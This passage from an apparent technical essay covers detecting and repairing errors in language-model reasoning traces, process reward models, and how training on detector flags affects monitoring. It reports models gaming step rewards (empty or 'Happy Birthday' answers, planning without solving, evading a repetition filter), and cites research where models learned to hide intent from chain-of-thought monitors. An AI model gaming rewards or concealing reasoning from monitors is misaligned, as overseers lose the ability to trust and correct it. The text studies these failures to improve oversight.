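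The differences in false alarms are less certain than they look, because each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty traces. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two and five false alarms. The gap between plain reasoning and the planned format in locating errors is large enough to take more seriously. The comparison across formats is also uneven, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions only for the subproblems and the template.

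Reviewers of real traces would probably do worse. The traces in the study averaged about four steps, and participants could compare six versions of the same solution, which made a number that differed in one version easy to spot. Participants also worked without flags. With a flag and a quotation, a reviewer might go directly to an error, or might accept a false alarm.

Even so, differences of this size would matter for monitoring. Suppose reviewers with these success rates read the 650 flagged traces from the earlier example. With plain reasoning, they would confirm about 153 of the 160 real errors and wrongly confirm 38 of the 490 false alarms, so about 80% of the confirmed flags would be correct. With subproblems, they would confirm about 145 real errors and 102 false alarms, so about 59% would be correct.

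## Using flags to correct an answer

A repair loop gives a flagged trace back to the model to fix. A typical loop has four stages:

1. A detector flags a step.
2. A program cuts the trace just before that step and keeps everything above the cut.
3. The model writes a new step and continues to a new answer.
4. The program decides whether to return the new answer or the old one.

Some loops tell the model to reconsider without cutting the flagged step, or they send back the whole question. In the last stage, a program can keep the old answer unless the new one passes a check. Samanta and colleagues needed a similar safeguard before revision produced a net gain.

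A loop's repair rate is the share of wrong traces that it makes right, and its damage rate is the share of right traces that it makes wrong. Even a loop with a much higher repair rate than damage rate can break more answers than it fixes if most of the traces were already right. For example, a loop with a 40% repair rate and a 5% damage rate, run on 100 wrong traces and 900 right ones, would fix 40 answers and break 45.

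### Choosing among complete answers

A less invasive way to use flags is to have the model write several complete traces independently and return the answer from the one with the fewest flags. Because the model finishes every trace before the program uses any flags, a false alarm can't delete a sound step or cause the model to abandon a right answer. It can still make the program choose a worse trace over a sound one. If the flags were pure noise, the program would choose at random, and its accuracy would on average match that of a single attempt.

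Using flags to choose among several traces can't return an answer that none of them reached. If a model solves a problem on 30% of independent attempts, five attempts have an 83% chance of including a correct one. If it solves the problem on 2% of attempts, the chance is about 10%, and even perfect flags can't raise it. Choosing also requires generating several full traces, whereas backtracking rewrites only the part after the cut.

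### Revision without outside feedback

The simplest loop has no separate detector. The model answers, reviews its own answer, and answers again. Several papers in 2023 reported that this worked, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy usually fell.

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two | Revision with the answer key |
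|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, word problems | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

In the last column, a program checks each answer against the answer key and stops the revision once the answer is right, so the damage rate is zero. GPT-3.5 fixed about 35% of its wrong answers to word problems this way, but without the key it broke more answers than it fixed. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards another plausible option on the common-sense questions, which are multiple choice. GPT-4 and Llama-2 answered only 200 questions per test. GPT-4's first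 drop on word problems is just eight questions and could be noise, but Llama-2's losses are far too large to be chance.

Two of the earlier successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. A third came from a weak first prompt, which didn't clearly tell the model to use all of the 20 to 30 given concepts in its sentences. Revision raised the share of concepts used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the share started at 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

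They also compared debate with majority voting at the same number of responses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's answers to word problems, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.0% after nine responses. A majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. Any repair loop should have to beat a baseline that uses as many model calls, and many papers don't report one.

### Backtracking from the true error

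To separate correction from detection, Tyen and colleagues gave a program the true position of the first error and had PaLM 2 continue from there. They wrote the original traces at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always takes its most likely next word. Repeating the step at that setting would have reproduced the error, so they did the following:

1. Keep the steps before the error and discard the rest.
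2. Generate up to eight replacements for the wrong step at temperature 1, which adds randomness, and take one that differs from the original.
3. Return to temperature 0 and let the model finish the trace.

The prompt didn't mention an error. The researchers left traces without errors unchanged. As a control, they repeated the procedure from randomly chosen locations to measure how much a second try helps by itself.

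| Task (average steps) | Wrong answers made right: true / random location | Right answers made wrong: true / random location |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting (11.7) | 23.5% / 11.8% | 11.1% / 15.6% |
| Swapped objects (5.4) | 43.9% / 20.4% | 6.7% / 6.7% |
| Logical deduction (8.3) | 36.9% / 21.6% | 11.4% / 13.3% |
| Arithmetic (5.0) | 18.0% / 10.6% | 0% / 8.9% |
| Brackets (24.5) | 18.1% / 5.2% | 6.8% / 15.9% |

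Knowing the error's location roughly doubles the repair rate on most tasks and more than triples it on the long bracket traces, where a random cut rarely lands near the error. On the shorter tasks, about half of the improvement comes from trying again.

Most tasks had only 45 traces with right answers, so the 6.7% loss for swapped objects is three traces. That percentage also includes right-answer traces that the program left alone, which were most of them, because it cut only those containing an error. A right answer that depends on an error is easy to lose when the trace is cut. Going by the published counts, the swapped objects task may have had as few as five right-answer traces with an error, in which case cutting them lost three of the five answers.

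Tyen and colleagues point out that the overall effect depends on the model's initial accuracy. At the rates for swapped objects, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The second figure is probably too low, because a model that accurate should write fewer right answers with errors in the trace, so the program would have fewer of them to cut.

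### Injecting doubt at the error

Theron left the wrong step in place and tried to make the model doubt it. The experiment used the same four small models, whose confidence ratings had stayed near 100% even at errors. Theron cut failed traces immediately after the first wrong step, replaced the model's two ratings with chosen values, and let it continue. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own ratings and added the sentence "Wait, I think Step k contains an error" after them, with the actual step number in place of k.

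Each condition had two prompts. The standard prompt only explained the ratings, while the "active" prompt also told the model to re-examine its earlier steps if its on-track rating was below 50%. Each model had 80 failed traces, except Phi-4, which had 25, and each trace was continued eight times in every condition. Including the sound traces described below, there were 27,568 continuations in total.

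| Share of failed traces that reached the right answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ratings | 21.4% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| Ratings set to 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Ratings set to 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| Ratings set to 10%, active prompt | 38.0% | 32.5% | 9.4% | 38.5% |
| "Wait" sentence | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |

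With the standard prompt, a 10% rating produced 3.7 to 22.5 points more corrections than a 95% rating. The two conditions differ only in the rating, so this is a fair test of whether the number matters. For deciding whether to use the 10% rating in a working system, the relevant comparison is with the model's own ratings, over which the gain was 1.8 to 21.5 points. Phi-4's results are the most striking but come from only 25 traces, and its 38.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 57%.

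Doubt also does harm when the flag is wrong. Theron gave the same low ratings to sound traces, cut at similar depths.

| Share of sound traces that still reached the right answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings set to 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| Ratings set to 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |
| Ratings set to 95%, active prompt | 89.8% | 76.2% | 69.3% | 90.3% |
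| Ratings set to 10%, active prompt | 84.0% | 53.4% | 58.3% | 81.2% |

The largest loss was 22.8 points, for Llama with the active prompt. In that condition, Llama wrote words that suggest rethinking, such as "wait" or "recalculate", in 92.3% of its continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from sound ones. The other models also reconsidered about as often in both cases. So the low rating seems to make the models reconsider whether or not the step is wrong, and they are poor at noticing when it was sound.

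### Is detection the bottleneck?

Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle to self-correction is finding mistakes, and Theron agrees. Both experiments show that outside information about the error helps, but that models still often fail to correct it. Even when PaLM 2 was given the true location of the mistake, 56% to 82% of its wrong answers stayed wrong. None of Theron's models exceeded 40% with any low-confidence rating, although Phi-4 reached 43% with the "Wait" sentence.

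Each model had solved every problem in Theron's test at least once, so impossible problems can't explain the low figures. From the published counts, the models were right on 42% to 61% of all their attempts at the intermediate-difficulty problems that supplied these traces. Failed traces come disproportionately from the harder of these problems, where a fresh attempt would probably succeed somewhat less often. A fresh attempt might well still do better than continuing from a flagged error, but Theron didn't test this. Keeping the wrong step in the context may itself make repair harder. A direct comparison of doubt, backtracking and a complete restart on the same traces would settle this and take little compute.

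I think poor detection is the first obstacle for these models, because a correction loop that acts on wrong flags turns right answers into wrong ones. But even with a perfect detector, the models would have failed to correct most of their errors.

### A case where repair fails

Hegde argues that repair is the main problem, at least for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on grade-school word problems. The detector, whose counts appeared earlier as an example, extracts the equations from a trace and computes four signals:

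- the share of equations that a computer algebra system confirms
- the overlap between the numbers in the question and those in the trace
- whether the trace ever computes the quantity that the question asks for
- whether each step uses only numbers from the question or from earlier steps

A classifier combines these signals with statistics about the words in the trace. Hegde thinks a better classifier would do little to raise the detector's AUROC of 0.741, because about two thirds of the wrong traces contained no false equation. The detector flagged only 12% of traces with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3% of right traces, so a flag is evidence against this type of error.

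#### Testing a trace on a changed question

Hegde's second check uses evidence from outside the trace. It turns the trace into a small program, changes one number in the question, and runs the program to predict the new answer. The model then answers the changed question. The check supports the trace if the two answers match and refutes it if they differ.

For the wrong solution to the problem about Janet's ducks, which began by multiplying the 16 eggs by the three she eats, the program is

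income = price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked).

With the price raised from $2 to $5, the program gives 5 × 41 = $205, but the model answered $450, so the check refuted the trace. It did so again with 32 eggs, where the program gives $178 and the model answered $72. The correct answers are $45 and $50, so the model was wrong both times. The mismatch shows that the model didn't follow a stable procedure. It would probably have looked similar if the original trace had been right and the model had made a mistake on the new question.

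The changed number had to affect the program's answer and occur only once in the question, among other conditions. Of the 1,319 questions, 937 met these conditions, and Hegde could automatically read the first answer to 847 of those.

| Result of the check | Right traces | Wrong traces | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 | 95 | 60.6% |
| Refuted | 122 | 484 | 20.1% |
| All | 268 | 579 | 31.6% |

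Support from the check nearly doubles the chance that a trace is right. Refutation is weaker evidence, because the check refuted 45.5% of right traces and 83.6% of wrong ones. But it caught 81.4% of the misread questions and wrong plans that did not show up in the arithmetic. Combining the two checks raised the AUROC on these questions from 0.740 to 0.773, but Hegde had already looked at the test set when exploring how to weight them, so the result needs repeating on new data.

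The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model always multiplied the number of eggs by the number eaten, the program would predict its answers perfectly, and the check would support the trace. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes on the changed questions, which should reduce false refutations, but their remaining errors may also be more consistent.

#### What the retries achieved

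The model retried all 540 questions that the first detector had flagged. Hegde classified each failure by type and guided each retry with worked examples for that type. The retries corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers (a repair rate of 12.3%) and made 50 of the 67 right answers wrong (a damage rate of 74.6%), for a net gain of eight correct answers.

Using the changed-question check to choose between the old and new answers got 382 questions right, compared with 375 for always taking the new one and 367 with no retries. None of these differences is statistically significant. The check determined the answer for only 90 questions, because it rarely supported a trace where the choice mattered.

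A perfect detector wouldn't have helped much. If all 540 retries had gone to wrong answers and the repair rate had stayed at 12.3%, the gain would have been about 66 questions, or five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate with the imperfect detector would have gained about the same. These estimates are rough because a better detector would flag different kinds of errors, which might be easier or harder to repair.

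Hegde's explanation is that most wrong traces have no correct steps to keep. Only 32.9% of them contained a false equation, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. By this count, at most 16% had a correct beginning, so most retries start over on a question the model has just failed. I think 16% is too low, because it assumes that a trace with no false equation has no correct steps. A model can start well and choose the wrong operation in its third line, and a detector that caught that mistake could let the retry keep the first two lines.

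Hegde recommends that researchers report repair and damage rates for whatever action a flag triggers, such as a retry, a call to a larger model or a human review. This seems right even if the numbers don't carry over to stronger models. AUROC measures only the detector, but whether its flags improve accuracy depends on what is done with them. The same detector could be useful with a careful repair method and harmful with a careless one. The repair and damage rates also determine how precise the flags have to be, and Hegde and Theron each derive this threshold.

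### Repairing translation traces

In mathematics, a repaired trace usually leads to an answer that is plainly right or wrong, but translation quality is a matter of degree. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) studied the traces of two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translating English sentences into seven languages. In one trace, Qwen translated a chick's "down" as *plumilla*, a pen nib, instead of *plumón*, and the mistake appeared in the final Spanish translation.

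GPT-5.2 judged each trace five times, and a flag counted if at least three judgments agreed. Bilingual annotators confirmed 93.1% of the flags on Qwen's Urdu traces but 50.0% on its Spanish ones. In Spanish, where most translations were good, GPT-5.2 often flagged reasonable word choices.

The researchers then altered the flagged traces in six ways and had the model translate again from each altered trace. The table shows how many flagged errors this resolved in five languages, leaving out Urdu and Cantonese.

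| Change to the trace | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning of doubt to the flagged sentence | 0–6% | 41–60% |
| Delete the sentence | 3–7% | 47–61% |
| Keep it and add a note on that error | 21–32% | 64–82% |
| Keep it and add notes on all the errors | 23–38% | 60–82% |
| Delete it and reason again from there | 50–62% | 52–70% |
| Write a new trace with the reference translation in view | 72–84% | 84–89% |

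Qwen mostly produced the same translation with or without the faulty sentence, so its output seems to depend little on single steps. Editing the trace of such a model can't do much to correct its answer.

Reasoning again from the point of the deleted sentence is the closest to backtracking, and it resolved at least half of the flagged errors in these languages. But it also lowered COMET, an automatic score of translation quality that usually lies between 0 and 1. The score fell slightly for Qwen in every language and by 0.07 to 0.20 for Ministral. Bao and Carpuat suggest that the new reasoning introduces new problems. A correction loop that stopped when the original flag disappeared would have counted many of these repairs as successes.

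When Qwen wrote a new trace with the reference in view, COMET rose by 0.107 in Urdu, its largest gain in any language, yet only one of 399 flagged errors counted as resolved. Either the translations improved everywhere except at the flagged points, or the test for resolved errors didn't work well in Urdu. The second seems more likely to me, and Cantonese shows a similar pattern, so the low resolution rates in these two languages are weak evidence that repair failed.

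### Training models to correct themselves

If repair is weak, training might strengthen it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned models to imitate examples of successful corrections. This barely worked, for two reasons. Some models learned to give their best answer first and then change almost nothing. Others learned to fix the mistakes in the training examples but not the different mistakes they made after training. On programming tasks, one such model repaired another model's faulty programs nearly as well as the best method in the study, but it made its own programs worse.

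Their method, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own mistakes. The model answers a problem, receives an instruction that there might be an error, and answers again. Training has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for the second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. This keeps it from moving all of its effort into the first attempt.
2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus on the second equal to α × (second reward − first reward), where each reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

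If α is 2, for example, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 for fixing a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong.

The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems. The repair and damage rates are calculated from the published shares of all problems.

| Method | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
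|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Self-Refine (prompting only) | 52.8% | 51.8% | 7% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Most of SCoRe's improvement came from a lower damage rate. The model learned to leave right answers alone, but it still fixed only about one wrong answer in seven. It fixed more in programming, with a repair rate of about 32% and a damage rate of about 6%.

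SCoRe's reported gain of 15.6 points in self-correction is the difference between losing 11.2 points on the second attempt and gaining 4.4. A better comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which reached 61.8% on the first attempt. SCoRe reached 64.4% after two attempts, 2.6 points higher. The extra attempt seems worthwhile when there is compute to spare. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over independent solutions gained 7.4 points, and using half of the budget for revisions gained 10.5.

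In SCoRe, the model judges for itself whether anything is wrong and rewrites the whole solution, without step-level flags. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so further rounds might not keep improving the answer. S²R, a later method cited in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to teach models to verify their answers as well as correct them.

The reasoning models that have become common since then learn to backtrack within a single trace, also through reinforcement learning. Huang, Tyen, Theron and Hegde did not test models of this kind, so the repair rates they report may be too low for current systems. It is still an open question whether a strong reasoning model would correct more answers when given the true error location than when making a fresh attempt.

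## Training a model on step-level flags

Backtracking and prompted revision leave the model unchanged, so it can make the same mistake on the next problem. Reinforcement learning can use flags to change the model. The model writes several traces for each problem, a program assigns them rewards, and training makes the text that received high rewards more likely.

In mathematics, the usual reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a 40-step trace ends in a wrong answer, this reward makes all 40 steps less likely, including the sound ones. A detector can direct the penalty at the faulty step, and it doesn't need an answer key. But the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

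### How step scores become a reward

Suppose a PRM gives step *t* a score *r*ₜ. An early step can lead to a later mistake, so standard reinforcement learning also gives each step credit or blame for what follows. The total is called the return:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later scores. The program subtracts a baseline, such as the average for other traces on the same problem, and the sign of the result determines whether the step becomes more or less likely. If γ is 1, the return of the first step is the sum of all the scores.

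Rewarding a model with the sum of its step scores encourages it to add filler. In this example, based on the problem about Janet's 16 eggs, the filler is five true but useless steps, such as "16 is an even number". The scores are invented.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, answer $18 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Sound, with filler | the same, plus five at 0.95 | 7.45 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
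| Starts with "3 + 4 = 8", answer $16 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.70 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| The same error, with filler | the same, plus five at 0.95 | 6.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "Let's see what the question asks", then nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a sum, the padded wrong solution scores more than twice as much as the short sound one. Averaging doesn't fix this, because the filler raises the wrong solution's average from 0.57 to 0.81. The product has the opposite bias, since every extra step lowers it. Merging the three sound steps into one step that scores 0.9 would raise the product from 0.73 to 0.90. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of the PRM's probability as a possible reward for each step. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product, so they also favour fewer steps.

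The filler does not affect the minimum, which ranks both sound solutions above both wrong ones. But a model can avoid a low minimum by never writing a step that could be wrong. The last row, which has the opening remark with no solution after it, gets the highest minimum in the table.

### Training on sums and minimums

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules in training. In their version of the minimum, the worst step and all the steps before it get the worst step's score as their return, because the earlier steps led the model there. Later steps get 0. They approximate this by reweighting the scores before adding them up:

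*r*ᵢ* = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*).

A small *T* puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At their setting of *T* = 0.1, the wrong solution in the table would get about 0.101 without filler and 0.102 with it.

One trace from their training had three planning steps followed by six steps of a faulty solution. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. When returns were computed by summing step scores, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns. Training on these returns would teach the model to plan without solving the problem. When returns were computed from the minimum score instead, all nine were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

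Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 competition problems, using a process reward model (PRM) trained on PRM800K. When they summed the PRM's step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at the 25th training update. By the 80th, its average over five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below its score of 39.5% before training. Using the minimum step score instead gave much better results.

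| Average over five benchmarks | Before | PRM only | Checked answers only | PRM, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as checked answers, and the runs that used it needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The mixture did best with every model, but in the run that averaged 53.3%, most of its lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two runs scored 60%. AMC23 scores seem to move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that the benchmark has 40 problems and that the gap is nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0% and the other two runs averaged 45.4% and 45.3%.

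The minimum delayed exploitation of the PRM but didn't prevent it. Around update 270 of the PRM-only run, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's scores kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment. The table gives each run's best saved checkpoint, so it leaves out the decline. A developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, because the PRM's scores would still be rising.

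The models found three ways to exploit the reward:

- **Planning without solving.** This came from summing the scores, as in the nine-step trace.
- **Writing one enormous step.** One version of the baseline subtracted an average step score at every step, so longer solutions lost more. The model learned to put everything into a single step, which defeats the purpose of checking each one.
- **Writing no solution.** The model answered "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM judges each step from the text up to that point, so it gave these a high score without any way to tell that no solution would follow.

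The last exploit relies on the weakness of the minimum shown in the egg example. A more accurate PRM of the same design might still be vulnerable, because the exploit doesn't depend on subtle mathematical errors. Checking some final answers against an answer key helps because an empty response can't match.

### Limiting the influence of step scores

Earlier, in 2022, Uesato and colleagues only had the model imitate the candidate steps that the PRM preferred. Because the model already writes such steps, this probably gives it fewer chances to discover strange text that scores well than hundreds of reinforcement-learning updates do. In 2025, DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts when it described how it trained its reasoning model R1.

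Agents can exploit step rewards much as models solving mathematics problems do. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on a reward for each turn as well as for the final result. After update 30, the turn rewards rose but the outcome rewards fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the turn rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. The step rewards had therefore added little to its success rate, though they did lead to longer reasoning and more frequent reflection.

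A developer can also use the scores only to select training examples. Zheng and colleagues' survey of process reward models (PRMs) describes PROF, which removes traces where the PRM's step scores conflict with the result, such as a right answer reached through low-scoring steps. This limits what the model can gain by exploiting the PRM's errors, since PROF also removes wrong answers with high-scoring steps. It still favours right answers whose steps score well.

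The survey also argues that PRMs are more vulnerable to padding than outcome rewards are, because length varies more between single steps in PRM800K than between whole traces (standard deviations of 71.7 and 50.6 tokens). This is weak evidence, much weaker than the collapsed training runs, because variation in length doesn't show that a model can exploit it.

Some methods assign credit to steps without judging their text. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes how GiGPO, a training method for agents, groups attempts that pass through an identical state and compares their outcomes. If several attempts reach the same web page and those that click "Search" succeed more often, the click gets credit. This works when states repeat exactly, which is common on websites but rare in free-running reasoning. The paper's own method uses a general-purpose model to judge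 the step, without training that model.

Finer scoring isn't always better. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), rewarding single tokens worked less well than rewarding whole steps in tasks with many turns, possibly because the token rewards added noise.

### Checking whether reported errors are real

A verifier that writes criticism can learn to exploit its reward. DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek released in November 2025, has a verifier that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the verifier were rewarded only for matching human scores, it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the correct low score and citing a flaw that doesn't exist.

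Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems reported in the verifier's criticism exist and justify its score. This is easier than finding errors from scratch, because the meta-verifier only has to examine the problems already reported. The verifier's reward multiplies its agreement with the human score by the meta-verifier's rating of the criticism, so a correct score with criticism rated 0.2 would earn 0.2 instead of 1.

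The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so human ratings would be stronger evidence that the criticism had improved.

Meta-verification addresses false alarms more directly than missed errors because it checks only the criticisms the verifier makes. If the verifier misses a gap in a proof, the proof still earns full marks. To find more of these gaps, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on new proofs, confirmed its criticisms with the meta-verifier and used the results to train the verifier further. The final system reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A learned verifier can therefore provide a useful reward for a strong model, at least with this much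 checking and regular retraining.

### What a clean trace means after training

A developer who trains a model on a detector's flags will usually see fewer of them. That could mean the model reasons better, or only that it writes text the detector doesn't flag.

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong, and a detector that raises no false alarms flags the traces for 80 of those wrong answers. After the model trains on these flags, the detector flags eight traces.

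| | Wrong traces | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| After: the model stopped making 72 of the errors | 28 | 8 | 29% |
| After: the model made the same number of errors in a form the detector misses | 100 | 8 | 8% |

An overseer can't distinguish the two outcomes from the flags. Recall falls even when the model truly improves, because training removes the errors the detector can find and leaves the ones it misses. An overseer who still assumed 80% recall would estimate that ten traces were wrong, when the true number was 28 or 100.

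An answer key would distinguish these two cases, but only on problems with known answers. It also wouldn't reveal faulty reasoning that led to a right answer, which is one of the main reasons to supervise steps.

Baker and colleagues found that penalising models for bad thoughts in their traces left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the models to hide their intent (summarised in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, 2025). This result only partly applies to honest mistakes. A model can often cheat without writing that it intends to, so removing that statement leaves the cheating intact. In a long calculation, however, the model may rely on the wrong step to get its answer. It can't always remove the step without changing the calculation, and correcting the step may be the easiest way to avoid the flag.

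When the model can't do the step correctly, or doesn't need to write it down, the two cases are more alike. It could skip the step, describe it vaguely or replace it with a confident assertion. None of this requires an intent to deceive, because training reinforces any wording that happens to score better.

Cheng and colleagues saw something similar with repetition. In one run that combined step scores with checked answers, the model began writing long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those responses no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed. This is only an analogy, because repetition is neither misbehaviour nor a reasoning error, but it shows that a model can learn to evade a detector even without misbehaviour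 to conceal.

### Whether to grade the trace

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) argues that supervising each step makes a model's reasoning easier to check, because it directly rewards the model for following a process that people endorse. Feedback on answers alone can reward a bad process that happens to succeed. The experiments kept the model that writes the solutions fixed and used the PRM to choose among its solutions, so they couldn't show whether the reasoning would stay easy to check under reinforcement learning.

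OpenAI now takes the opposite position for its reasoning models. In guidelines for reinforcement learning published on September 29, 2026, it said that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues recommend more generally that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring, since the ability to monitor traces may be fragile.

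Such a rule can be hard to keep. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen traces in some training runs despite a policy against it. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the company's Instant and mini models, and OpenAI discovered the problem only with a new automated system. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, although it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. OpenAI still expects that enough grading of traces would cause obvious damage.

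This concern also applies to unintentional mistakes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) defined monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect "mistakes or unsafe behavior" from a model's reasoning and actions. A trace that hid ordinary errors would therefore be less monitorable, even if the model intended no harm.

The two positions conflict less when the model writes a separate solution after its trace. A developer could grade every step of the solution and leave the trace out of the reward. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier grades the finished proof, which has to be checkable anyway because it is the output readers use. The reward would still encourage valid steps in the solution, while putting less pressure on the exploratory reasoning to look good. Some pressure could remain, since habits the model learns from writing solutions may carry over to the trace.

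This arrangement loses some of the benefit of step-level feedback. A model that tries three methods and reports one gets no direct feedback on the two it abandoned, and the written proof may not reflect how the model found it. That loss seems acceptable for the sake of monitoring, especially since most errors in abandoned approaches never affect the answer. The arrangement is less attractive when there is no separate solution to grade, as in many agent tasks.

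### A detector kept out of training

As a compromise, developers who want to reward steps in the trace can train on one detector and monitor with another that never affects the reward. If the training detector's flags fall but the held-out detector's don't, the model has probably learned to avoid the training detector's flags rather than the errors themselves. A held-out detector that reads the complete response should easily flag "Happy Birthday" in place of a proof.

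Subtler errors are harder, because detectors tend to miss the same ones, as the small and medium models in *Reasoning Jury* did.

Suppose two detectors each catch 80 of 100 errors, and training against the first removes every error it catches. The recall of the second, held-out detector on the remaining 20 depends on how much the errors caught by the two detectors overlap.

| Errors that both detectors miss before training | Errors left after training | Caught by the held-out detector | Its recall |
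|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent misses) | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 12 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 20 (identical misses) | 20 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, the held-out detector loses half of its recall even though training never used its outputs. This example assumes that the model only stops making errors. If the model also learned to make new errors that the first detector misses, the held-out detector could do even worse.

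A held-out detector is therefore most useful if it relies on different evidence from the training detector. Two language models trained on PRM800K would probably miss many of the same errors. A formal checker, or a test like Hegde's that changes a number in the question, would fail in different ways. Either could be a better held-out detector than a second PRM with a slightly higher benchmark score.

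Developers can also train on the held-out detector indirectly. If they train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags from that detector, they are selecting for text it does not flag. This selection is much weaker than a reward at every update, but its effect can add up over many releases. Keeping one detector for development and another for a final check would reduce the problem.

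Whichever detector developers hold out, they need to measure its recall again on the trained model. That requires people to label errors in a fresh sample of the model's traces, including traces that neither detector flagged. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests so that other developers can track changes over time and test new training methods. For step-level detection, the equivalent would be to label the model's traces on the same problems before and after training. If the held-out detector catches 80% of the errors before training and 40% after, its flags can still be useful, but an unflagged trace is much weaker evidence of correct reasoning than it was before.

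## How accurate a detector must be for each use

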